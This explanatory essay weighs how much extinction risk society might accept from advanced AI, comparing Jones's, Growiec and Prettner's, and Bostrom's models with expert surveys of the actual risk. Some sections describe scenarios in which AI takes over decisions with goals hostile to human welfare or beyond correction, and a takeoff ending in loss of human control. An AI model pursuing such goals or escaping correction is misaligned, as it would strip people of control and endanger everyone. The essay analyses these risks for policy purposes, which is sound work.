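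Poorer people's willingness to accept risk from AI depends on their sharing in the gains, but everyone bears the risk of extinction whether or not they benefit. If AI raises growth for people on $13,000 from 2% to only 3%, their break-even risk with γ = 2 falls from 15% to 5%. If AI adds nothing to their growth, their break-even risk is zero. A company in California therefore can't justify a 10% risk by pointing to the needs of people in Malawi unless they receive the benefits.

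The people making the decision may not resemble either group. Jones told SIEPR that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner note that the same may be true of political leaders, and that competition could push both into gambles they would otherwise refuse.

The formula fails at very low incomes. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative for anyone who consumes less than one-seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Negative utility implies a life worse than death, but many people live on less than this and plainly don't see their lives that way. A model of the whole world would need a different utility function for its poorest people.

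### How curved is utility?

Changing γ from 1 to 2 changes the break-even risk by a factor of seven, so the evidence on γ matters. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how people's consumption responds to risk and returns. Journals tend to publish larger estimates, and the values economists use in their models are larger still. After correcting for publication bias, Elminejad and colleagues found an average γ of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance.

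Other methods widen the range of estimates for γ. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* reports median values from 0.6 to 13.2, based on people's answers about hypothetical choices. The estimates varied with the kind of choice, such as taking risks, spreading consumption over time, or giving to others. Jones's models use a single γ for all of these, although the decision to build AI involves every one of them.

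The prices people put on their own safety suggest a low γ. As people get richer, they pay more to avoid a given risk of death. In Jones's utility function, a 1% rise in consumption increases the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/v percent, or about 2.2% with γ = 2. Kaplow, in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, points out that estimates from labor and product markets are only 0.5 to 0.6%, which is hard to reconcile even with a γ below 1. Taken literally, these estimates imply a γ of around 0.4. Welfare with 10% growth would then be infinite at Jones's discount rate, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable.

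These estimates mostly compare Americans with somewhat different incomes, and *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) found that they give nonsensical results for much poorer countries. An elasticity of 0.5 means that someone with a fiftieth of US consumption would value a year of life at 42 years of consumption, compared with 6 years for an American. It seems unlikely that people who struggle to buy food would pay so large a share of their income for safety. So the elasticity is probably higher across large differences in income, which are the differences that matter for judging explosive growth.

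Values of γ between 1 and 2 seem the most reasonable, though the finance studies are a reason to consider higher ones. At γ = 1.5, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of 10% for growth of 10% and 17% for infinite consumption. Across values from 1 to 2, the break-even risk is roughly 5 to 35% for AI that brings 10% growth and no medical benefits. More data on today's investors and shoppers won't narrow this range much, because none of them has become 50 times richer.

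### Changing the other assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the case with γ = 2, 10% growth and unchanged mortality.

| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's figures | 4.9% |
| Growth without AI is zero | 12% |
| Growth without AI is 1% | 7.3% |
| Growth without AI is 3% | 3.4% |
| Half the population gains nothing from AI | 2.5% |
| Extinction is twice as bad as the deaths alone | 2.5% |
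| The disaster kills half of humanity and halves the survivors' consumption | 8.7% |
| The danger returns every year | 0.1% a year |

Growth without AI could well be lower than 2%. Growiec and Prettner mention aging populations and the rising difficulty of making discoveries, though they think narrow AI could offset some of the slowdown. A country that expects to stagnate has a stronger reason to accept the risk of AI, because the future it would have without AI is worth less.

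Counting extinction as worse than the deaths alone halves the limit, as in the earlier example of a 50% gain in income. The milder disaster has a limit of 8.7%, less than twice the limit for extinction, because this way of counting makes losing half of humanity about half as bad as losing all of it.

The most doubtful assumption is that the danger comes only once. If AI stays dangerous for as long as people use it, the highest acceptable hazard is about 0.1% a year with γ = 2 and 0.75% with γ = 1. If the danger comes with each new generation of models, the benefits of each generation should have to justify its own risk. A model that brought 10% growth could justify a risk of 4.9%. A later model that took the economy from 10% growth to infinite consumption could justify a risk of only 2.4%, because most of the gain would already have been achieved.

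### Adding ordinary growth to the first model

In Jones's model of how long to run AI, the economy stops growing when the AI is switched off. Houlden instead lets consumption grow at 2% a year afterwards, and spreads the danger over the time the AI runs. With γ close to 1, growth of 10% and a hazard of 1%, the best length of time to run AI drops from 37 years to 15. AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth to what people would get anyway, and extinction destroys a future that would have kept improving.

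When utility is more curved, the change can remove the case for running AI. A year of AI raises consumption 8% above its ordinary path forever. With γ = 2 and the same 2% effective discount rate as before, that gain is worth 0.08 × 25 = 2 units of welfare, while a 1% chance of losing the whole future lowers expected welfare by 0.01 × 325 = 3.25 units. Society should therefore not run the AI for even one year, whereas the optimum in Jones's version was 4.5 years. Ordinary growth makes much less difference when AI brings 30% growth, because 2% is small by comparison.

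Houlden also considers pausing before deployment, assuming the extra time makes AI safer. In his examples, a six-month pause lowers the yearly hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the safety improvement is the larger of the two. The effect on welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.3%.

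He then calculated the best length for the pause, assuming that the hazard falls steadily during it. His original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, but in most cases the best choice was no pause. In August 2025 he announced an error in the code, which had accepted solutions that were better than similar choices without checking whether a very different choice was better still. With the corrected code, some pause is best in more of the cases. The original post therefore understates the case for waiting, and its results are not reliable evidence that pauses are wasteful.

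### Scenarios in which the danger comes later

Growiec and Prettner explore delayed dangers in more detail. They consider *transformative AI*, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, and what happens if it takes over the important decisions. Four probabilities determine the outcome: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that, if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them later (p₄). The chance of an existential catastrophe is

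p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone who puts each probability at 50% gets 19%.

The second term covers disasters that Jones's one-time gamble leaves out, including the mounting side effects of growth. An AI might pursue a definition of human welfare that omits something essential, such as fresh water, and do no harm until it discovers how to produce everything else without fresh water. Or the AI might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy themselves.

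For their main results, Growiec and Prettner assume γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year with AI in control, compared with 1.75% otherwise. They conclude that society should build transformative AI only under strict conditions:

- If extinction is certain to follow, it must come at least 196 years after the takeover.
- If there is one immediate chance of extinction, it must be below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.)
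- If there is a 0.003% immediate risk and a further risk of extinction after 50 years, the later risk must be below 1.2%.
- If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, society should never build it.

These limits are far stricter than Jones's, even though the growth rate is three times as high, mainly because the utility function behind them implicitly puts a higher value on life. The function has no separate constant for the value of being alive, so that value depends on how far consumption is above subsistence. The results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence level. US consumption per person is close to $47,000 a year, so this ratio would mean that people can subsist on one dollar a year.

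At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $20 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. The table shows the limit on immediate risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption and the other assumptions stay the same.

| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit if a year of life is worth 6 |
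|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The other limits also loosen. With γ = 1.5, certain extinction becomes acceptable after 63 years instead of 196, largely because a 3% discount rate gives little weight to anything later. In another scenario, the hazard rises with consumption towards a maximum, and the highest acceptable maximum increases from 0.009% a year to about 0.5%. The scenarios are still useful for thinking about how AI could go wrong after a good start, but 0.28% is not a credible estimate of the risk that people should accept.

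Their estimates of what safety is worth are more credible because they use γ = 1, where the implied value of life is closer to Jones's. Society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction from an AI that brings 30% growth. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the figure is still 80%. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year would make up for an 80% cut in a little over five years.

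## Choosing whose lives count and how far ahead

The limits in the last section came from adding up people's welfare over time and giving less weight to later years. People who agree about what AI will do can still reach opposite answers if they disagree about whose welfare to count or how much to discount later years. If only people now alive count, AI that cured aging could be worth a very large risk, because without it everyone alive today will die within decades. But a small risk of extinction can outweigh anything AI could do for the living if we also count everyone who might be born over the next million years.

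### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) asks whether launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would on average lengthen or shorten the lives of people who already exist. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player can stay safe by refusing to play. People alive today have no safe option, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

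The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens expected life when

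(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the break-even risk is 33%. It rises to 67% if life after AI is also twice as good as life today.

Expected remaining life is an average, so it can be long even when immediate death is likely. With a 90% risk that everybody dies immediately, it is still 140 years. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he adds several complications to the model.

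### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, the annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before AI and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch, while safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate r. Rearranging his solution shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

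If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, p* is about 19%. At that level of risk, another year of work would lower it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and each would have had an 81% chance of benefiting from the launch, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and one that starts at 20% takes eight months. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk is down to 69%, because waiting longer reduces it so slowly. If safety work removes half the risk each year, it is best to wait until the risk falls to 3.4%, which takes only a few years. The wait is therefore longest when safety progress is slow but not negligible.

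The table adds Bostrom's complications one at a time, in the case where safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. The waits are Bostrom's own figures. The break-even risks are calculated from his formulas and apply to a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% |
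|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success gives 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also, people discount later years at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after AI is twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, extra years are worth less in a longer life | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference to the break-even risk. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years with AI discounts to 33 years, and one of 40 years without it discounts to 18, so AI less than doubles the discounted length of a life. A better life after AI favors an earlier launch, but only up to a point. Once the gain is large enough, the main concern is the chance of getting it at all, and waiting can improve that chance. For the last row, Bostrom takes a curvature of 0.26 from health economics and applies it to years of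 life instead of consumption.

### Hurrying, then pausing

Bostrom thinks safety research will probably go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself and use it in the research. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. The two fast periods last 1.3 years in total and cut the risk roughly in half.

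Suppose that such a system is five years away and that safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. A 50% risk today would fall to 39% by the time the system arrived. With the assumptions in the last row of the table, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to 20%. If developers could skip the five-year wait, doing so and still pausing for 1.3 years would be better by Bostrom's calculations, even though the risk at launch would be 26%. About 12% of the people now alive would die during the five-year wait.

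The best pause is longer when people are dying more slowly. In this example, it would be 6.3 years if ordinary medicine cut the death rate to that of young adults just as the system arrived. The best pause would be shorter if nearly superintelligent systems made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons.

Another version of the model includes safety tests. Each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk, so testing can expose a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The tests raise expected welfare by at most 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes they are infrequent and not very sensitive. Developers no longer need to fix a launch date in advance. If they are willing to act on bad results, they can launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't.

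### Conflicts between the living

The best launch date varies from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting, then by Bostrom's formula someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left nearly thirteen years. People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

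Many theories of public policy are *prioritarian*, meaning they give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, since the old and sick are badly off and cannot wait. He considers the objection that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, which would shift priority to the young and favor a later date. He answers that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which he expects successful AI to relieve. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

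### What Bostrom concludes

His summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then being ready to pause briefly before using it widely. He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It could push the work into military programs or less careful countries, let computing power build up so that later progress is dangerously sudden, or become a permanent ban.

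Bostrom says the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It leaves out future generations, and nobody has full control over the timing. He also isn't entirely consistent about how strong the result is. In the paper, he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he calls it "plausible". In the comments on that version, he told readers that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, and that he thinks of it as one view that deserves some influence alongside others.

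### How much depends on near-immortality

Several readers of the forum version objected that Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, but said that his fuller models do not always favor an immediate launch even if people could live for a billion years. The next table applies his formulas to other lifespans and supports this claim.

| Remaining life expectancy if AI succeeds | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discounting |
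|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 100 years | 60% | 27% |
| 200 years | 80% | 36% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| A billion years | almost 100% | 45% |

With discounting, most of the case for taking the risk comes from the first couple of centuries of extra life. The break-even risk of 44% is also much closer to the 29% that Jones calculated for AI that halves mortality.

A more damaging objection is that the paper never estimates how likely people are to get longer lives without superintelligence, so its main results assume that they won't. Bostrom does model the arrival of effective anti-aging treatments, and he acknowledges that they could push the best launch date back considerably. He replied to one reader that progress on longevity has been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he sees that possibility as another reason for any pause to come late.

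### Unequal shares of the gain

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the break-even risk would be about 0.001%.

A less extreme case shows how an average can hide who benefits. If one person in a hundred gets 1,400 years and everyone else stays at 40, average life expectancy is 54 years and the break-even risk is 25%. Yet 99 people in a hundred would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he treats that question as outside the paper's scope.

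Like Jones's models, Bostrom's simple model treats a 97% chance of killing everybody the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Another reader pointed out that most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and that anyone who cares about humanity's survival should think a 97% chance of killing everybody is even worse. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

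### What people want besides long lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a well-behaved superintelligence would probably extend lives radically. He objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. Häggström guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would reject even a 1% risk of human extinction in exchange for living to 1,000.

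Jan Kulveit made a similar point in a comment on the forum version, saying that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that many want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that wanting one's children to live well favors a later launch, but wanting one's parents to live well favors an earlier one. In the paper he suggests that these two wishes roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has put off and may never write.

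That reply is unconvincing, because people who exist now wish for humanity to continue, and a view that serves them could reasonably include that wish. The strength of the wish matters, though, and the evidence on it is mixed. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, argued that almost any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on future generations than on current citizens, and often leave them large debts. A reader who agreed with Bostrom cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

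The wish would not have to be very strong to change the result. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their expected lifespan for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait increases from eight months to 11 years. Expected life falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table increases to at least four years, including those that had been zero. The case for hurrying therefore holds only if people are almost entirely indifferent to what happens after them, at least when success would bring them such long lives.

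Habryka also applied the same reasoning to earlier generations. Someone in 1700 with 40 years left to live would have gained, on average, from a plan with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 95% chance of killing everyone, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years, which is more than 40. If each generation had accepted such gambles whenever it could, humanity would very probably be extinct by now.

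### Who gets to accept the risk

Häggström thinks that launching superintelligence should require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, and Häggström calls this omission a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". He also fears that policymakers will remember the paper's conclusion and forget its caveats.

Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison gives the patient no say. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the options. He expects the processes that settle the matter won't be fully legitimate anyway, and thinks it useful to know which way to nudge them. He agreed that people would probably quote his paper out of context.

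Bostrom is right that an analysis can help whoever makes the decision. But surgery is a poor comparison, because one patient's operation doesn't kill other people who refused it. A majority vote would solve only part of this problem, because an older majority could vote to launch early and impose a risk on younger people who had good reason to wait.

### Counting people who may never be born

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for putting safety before speed. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered how many happy lives advanced technology could support if people settled other parts of the universe. Every year of delay loses an enormous number of those lives. He nevertheless concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should try to maximize the chance that this future happens at all rather than make it arrive sooner. His title referred to the lives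 lost through delay, but according to a forum reference entry of the same name, writers now mostly use the phrase for what extinction would destroy.

Simple arithmetic explains his conclusion. Suppose a good future would last a billion years. Delaying it by one year loses a billionth of its value, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth. Removing one percentage point of risk is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. If only existing people count, each year of delay in Bostrom's 2026 model loses about 2.4% of the value because people keep dying, so removing one percentage point from an already low risk is worth a delay of only five months.

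In 2003 Bostrom thought that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of the safety-first conclusion. His 2026 paper weakens that conclusion, finding that they should often launch AI while a substantial risk remains.

In his 2020 book The Precipice, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity is probably near the beginning of its history, so extinction in this century would destroy far more than the lives of the people alive at the time. He thinks humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction and keep it low, and would then have plenty of time to decide what to do next. Ord does not want to stop technological progress forever, because that would also forfeit most of what humanity could achieve.

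Many people deny that a life that never begins is a loss in the way a death is. There could also be so many possible people that, if they counted equally, the interests of everyone now alive would hardly affect the decision, an uncomfortable implication that one of Bostrom's supporters on the forum emphasized. A long delay would then be worthwhile if it made extinction slightly less likely, even if billions of people died of curable diseases in the meantime.

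### When a longer view favors more risk

Jones found that whether giving more weight to the future calls for more caution depends on whether AI lengthens lives. To give the future more weight, he lowered his effective discount rate from the 2% used in the last section to 0.55% and recalculated the break-even risk for AI that makes consumption infinite.

| γ | Same mortality, original discounting | Same mortality, less discounting | Half the deaths, original discounting | Half the deaths, less discounting |
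|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

If mortality stays the same, the break-even risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls towards zero. This is because AI only brings forward wealth that ordinary growth would deliver later, while extinction would destroy a future that counts for more at a lower discount rate.

If AI halves the death rate, the effective discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%. With γ = 2, the future without AI is worth about 1,230 units of welfare. A future in which AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate is worth 7/0.0005 = 14,000 units. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 1,230/14,000, or 91%.

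As before, much of this value comes from the extra population growth. Jones says the result doesn't depend on that growth, and gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The population then doubles once, and the break-even risk is 50%, which is still very high but far below 91%.

Both examples also assume that nobody would ever achieve the longer lives without AI. Suppose humanity has 10,000 years ahead of it and ordinary medicine would double lifespans a century from now. In Jones's example with fixed births, AI would then add only one century of longer lives, and the break-even risk would fall from 50% to 0.5%. For someone who takes the long view, the quality of the cures matters less than whether dangerous AI is the only way to get them.

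### Whether later welfare should count for less

Economists discount future money for two main reasons. The first is that people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will be worth less to them. The utility function already accounts for this. The second, *pure time preference*, is that welfare itself counts for less simply because it comes later. In 1928 the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey called discounting later welfare in this way "ethically indefensible".

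The dispute became prominent in 2006, when Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern saw no good reason to value people less because they are born later. He still discounted their welfare by 0.1% a year because humanity might become extinct before they were born. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year amounts to a 9.5% chance over a century.

William Nordhaus, who also studied climate change, objected that such a low rate did not match how people save and invest, and that it could require large sacrifices from people today for much richer descendants. His own model at the time used a pure time preference of 1.5%. At that rate, the welfare of someone living a century from now has 22% of the weight of the same welfare today, compared with 90% at Stern's rate.

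The discount rate strongly affects how long it is worth waiting for safer AI. If most of the future's value depends on AI arriving safely, each year of delay loses a share of that value equal to the discount rate. Removing one percentage point of risk then justifies waiting about eight months at Nordhaus's rate and ten years at Stern's. If life before AI also has substantial value, each year of delay loses less, so longer waits make sense at either rate.

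Market behavior is decent evidence of how people weigh their own later years, which is what Bostrom's 3% represents. It is weaker evidence of how much a government should value people who aren't born yet and can't take part in the market. Stern's reason seems better for them. But when the decision is about AI, the break-even calculation already includes the chance that AI causes extinction, so to avoid counting that danger twice, the discount rate should cover only other dangers, such as nuclear war and asteroids.

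Those other dangers don't have to stay constant, either. If they carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. If AI permanently halved that annual risk, the expected future would double to 2,000 years, which would justify an extinction risk from AI of up to 50%. If people could halve the annual risk without AI a century later, the break-even risk from AI would be about 5%.

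## Comparing the acceptable risk with estimates of the actual risk

If only people alive today count, AI that raised growth to 10% without improving health could justify a one-time extinction risk of roughly 5 to 35%, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Estimates of the actual risk range from about 0.1% to 75%. Experts disagree, but part of this spread exists because they answered different questions.

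### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. One version of the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Jones notes that the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

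The question sets no time frame, and it combines extinction with a loss of control that people might survive and still live fairly comfortably. The answers are also three years old. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* on methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

Small changes in wording can greatly change researchers' answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median dates for "full automation of labor" and for machines that can do most human professions were more than 69 years apart, though the two sound similar. Many respondents had probably not thought hard about either.

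Newer polls of researchers are smaller. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. In an October poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but that answer can't be converted into a probability.

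Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on the question. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, three times the researchers' figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

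### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The most useful recent figures come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In May and June 2026, the panel's organizers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They asked separately about a slow future, in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

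| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The same experts estimated a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A low threshold also explains the high estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn out catastrophic within five years. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. Covid-19 exceeded both thresholds, and governments cannot use a limit calculated for extinction to judge the risk of events of that size.

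In an earlier project, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked on the question together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

### Present systems and a full-speed transition

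Evidence about today's models is more direct but covers less. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It relied less on safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because this reassurance rests mainly on limited abilities, it weakens as models become more capable and offers little support for a decision about systems that could bring 10% growth.

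At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75% risk of catastrophe in a worked example. The figure covers a full-speed "takeoff" from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every mental task. The group expects this to take 18 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and treats the project's inputs as judgments, because nobody has measured them. Spread evenly over 18 months, a 75% risk is a hazard of 7.7% a month, compared with Jones's illustrative hazard of 1% a year.

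*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports personal estimates from three people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, estimated about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimated 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

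These people know the technology well, which is a reason to take them seriously. But they have no record of past AI catastrophes to calibrate against, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is right that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

### Putting the estimates on one scale

A probability p over T years converts to a span of S years as

1 − (1 − p)^(S/T),

if the danger accrues evenly. The table converts the estimates to the 24 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050.

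| Estimate | Outcome | As stated | Converted to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% (median) or 16% (mean), no deadline | Impossible |
| Concerned experts in the joint project | Existential catastrophe | 20% by 2100 | 7% |
| Skeptics in the joint project | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.04% |
| Hinton, 2026 | Extinction | 10% in ten years | 22% |
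| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 10% by 2100 | 3.4% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 2% by 2100 | 0.7% |
| AI Futures Project | Loss of control | 75% in an 18-month takeoff | Depends on whether such a takeoff happens |

Assuming that risk accrues evenly over time is often a mistake. If Hinton has a single transition in mind and expects it within ten years, his estimate of the risk by 2050 is still about 10%. The expert panel put the risk by 2050 at 5% under rapid progress, so its members expect more of the risk to come early than the formula implies.

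Jones's limits apply to an immediate risk, but a catastrophe in 2075 would take less from people now alive, many of whom will have died of something else by then. At the 2% effective discount rate behind those limits, the panel's rapid-progress forecast (1% by 2030, another 4 percentage points by 2050 and another 5 by 2100) is about as bad as an immediate risk of 6%, and its slow-progress forecast is about as bad as one of 1%. Choosing rapid progress over slow therefore adds the equivalent of roughly 5 points of immediate risk, or about 2.5 if the average catastrophe in the forecast is half as bad as extinction.

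Estimates of total risk also have to be split by cause, because only the part that comes from AI counts against building it. Growiec and Prettner report a Metaculus forecast of a 5% risk by 2100, of which about 3 points come from AI. Toby Ord puts the total for the coming century at one in six (about 17%), with about 10 points from AI. In the 2026 panel, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. Subtracting the risk from AI leaves about 5 points for other causes. If progress is slow, AI's 2% is around 30% of the total, which also leaves about 5 points. These calculations from medians are rough, but they suggest the experts don't expect advanced AI to protect people much from nuclear war or pandemics. The forecasts therefore don't support the argument that AI would offset its own danger by reducing other risks.

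### Mean or median

Suppose a government consults ten advisers it trusts equally. Nine put the risk at 1% and one puts it at 60%, so the median is 1% and the mean is 6.9%. Expected welfare with AI is (1 − δ) × U, and averaging this over the ten estimates of δ gives (1 − 0.069) × U, so the decision depends on the mean. If the limit is 4.9%, the government would build AI if it used the median but not if it used the mean.

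The median doesn't depend on how large the highest answers are, while a few careless high answers can inflate the mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0 to 70%. So about one researcher in twenty answered 70% or more, and those answers contribute at least 3.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean. A decision-maker with reason to distrust those answers can give them less weight, but should do the same with confident answers of zero.

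Some forecasters prefer a geometric mean, which multiplies n estimates together and takes the nth root. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, pooled estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an accidental biological or chemical disaster into 2.6%, where the ordinary mean would be 4.3%. The choice of mean matters more when the estimates are further apart. For the two camps in the joint project, the ordinary mean is 10% and the geometric mean is 1.5%, on opposite sides of the 4.9% limit. The geometric mean is reasonable when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence about the same question, but it suits this decision less well, because one person who is nearly certain that AI is safe can pull the result close to zero even if everyone else is worried. A government that can't tell which camp is right should use the ordinary mean.

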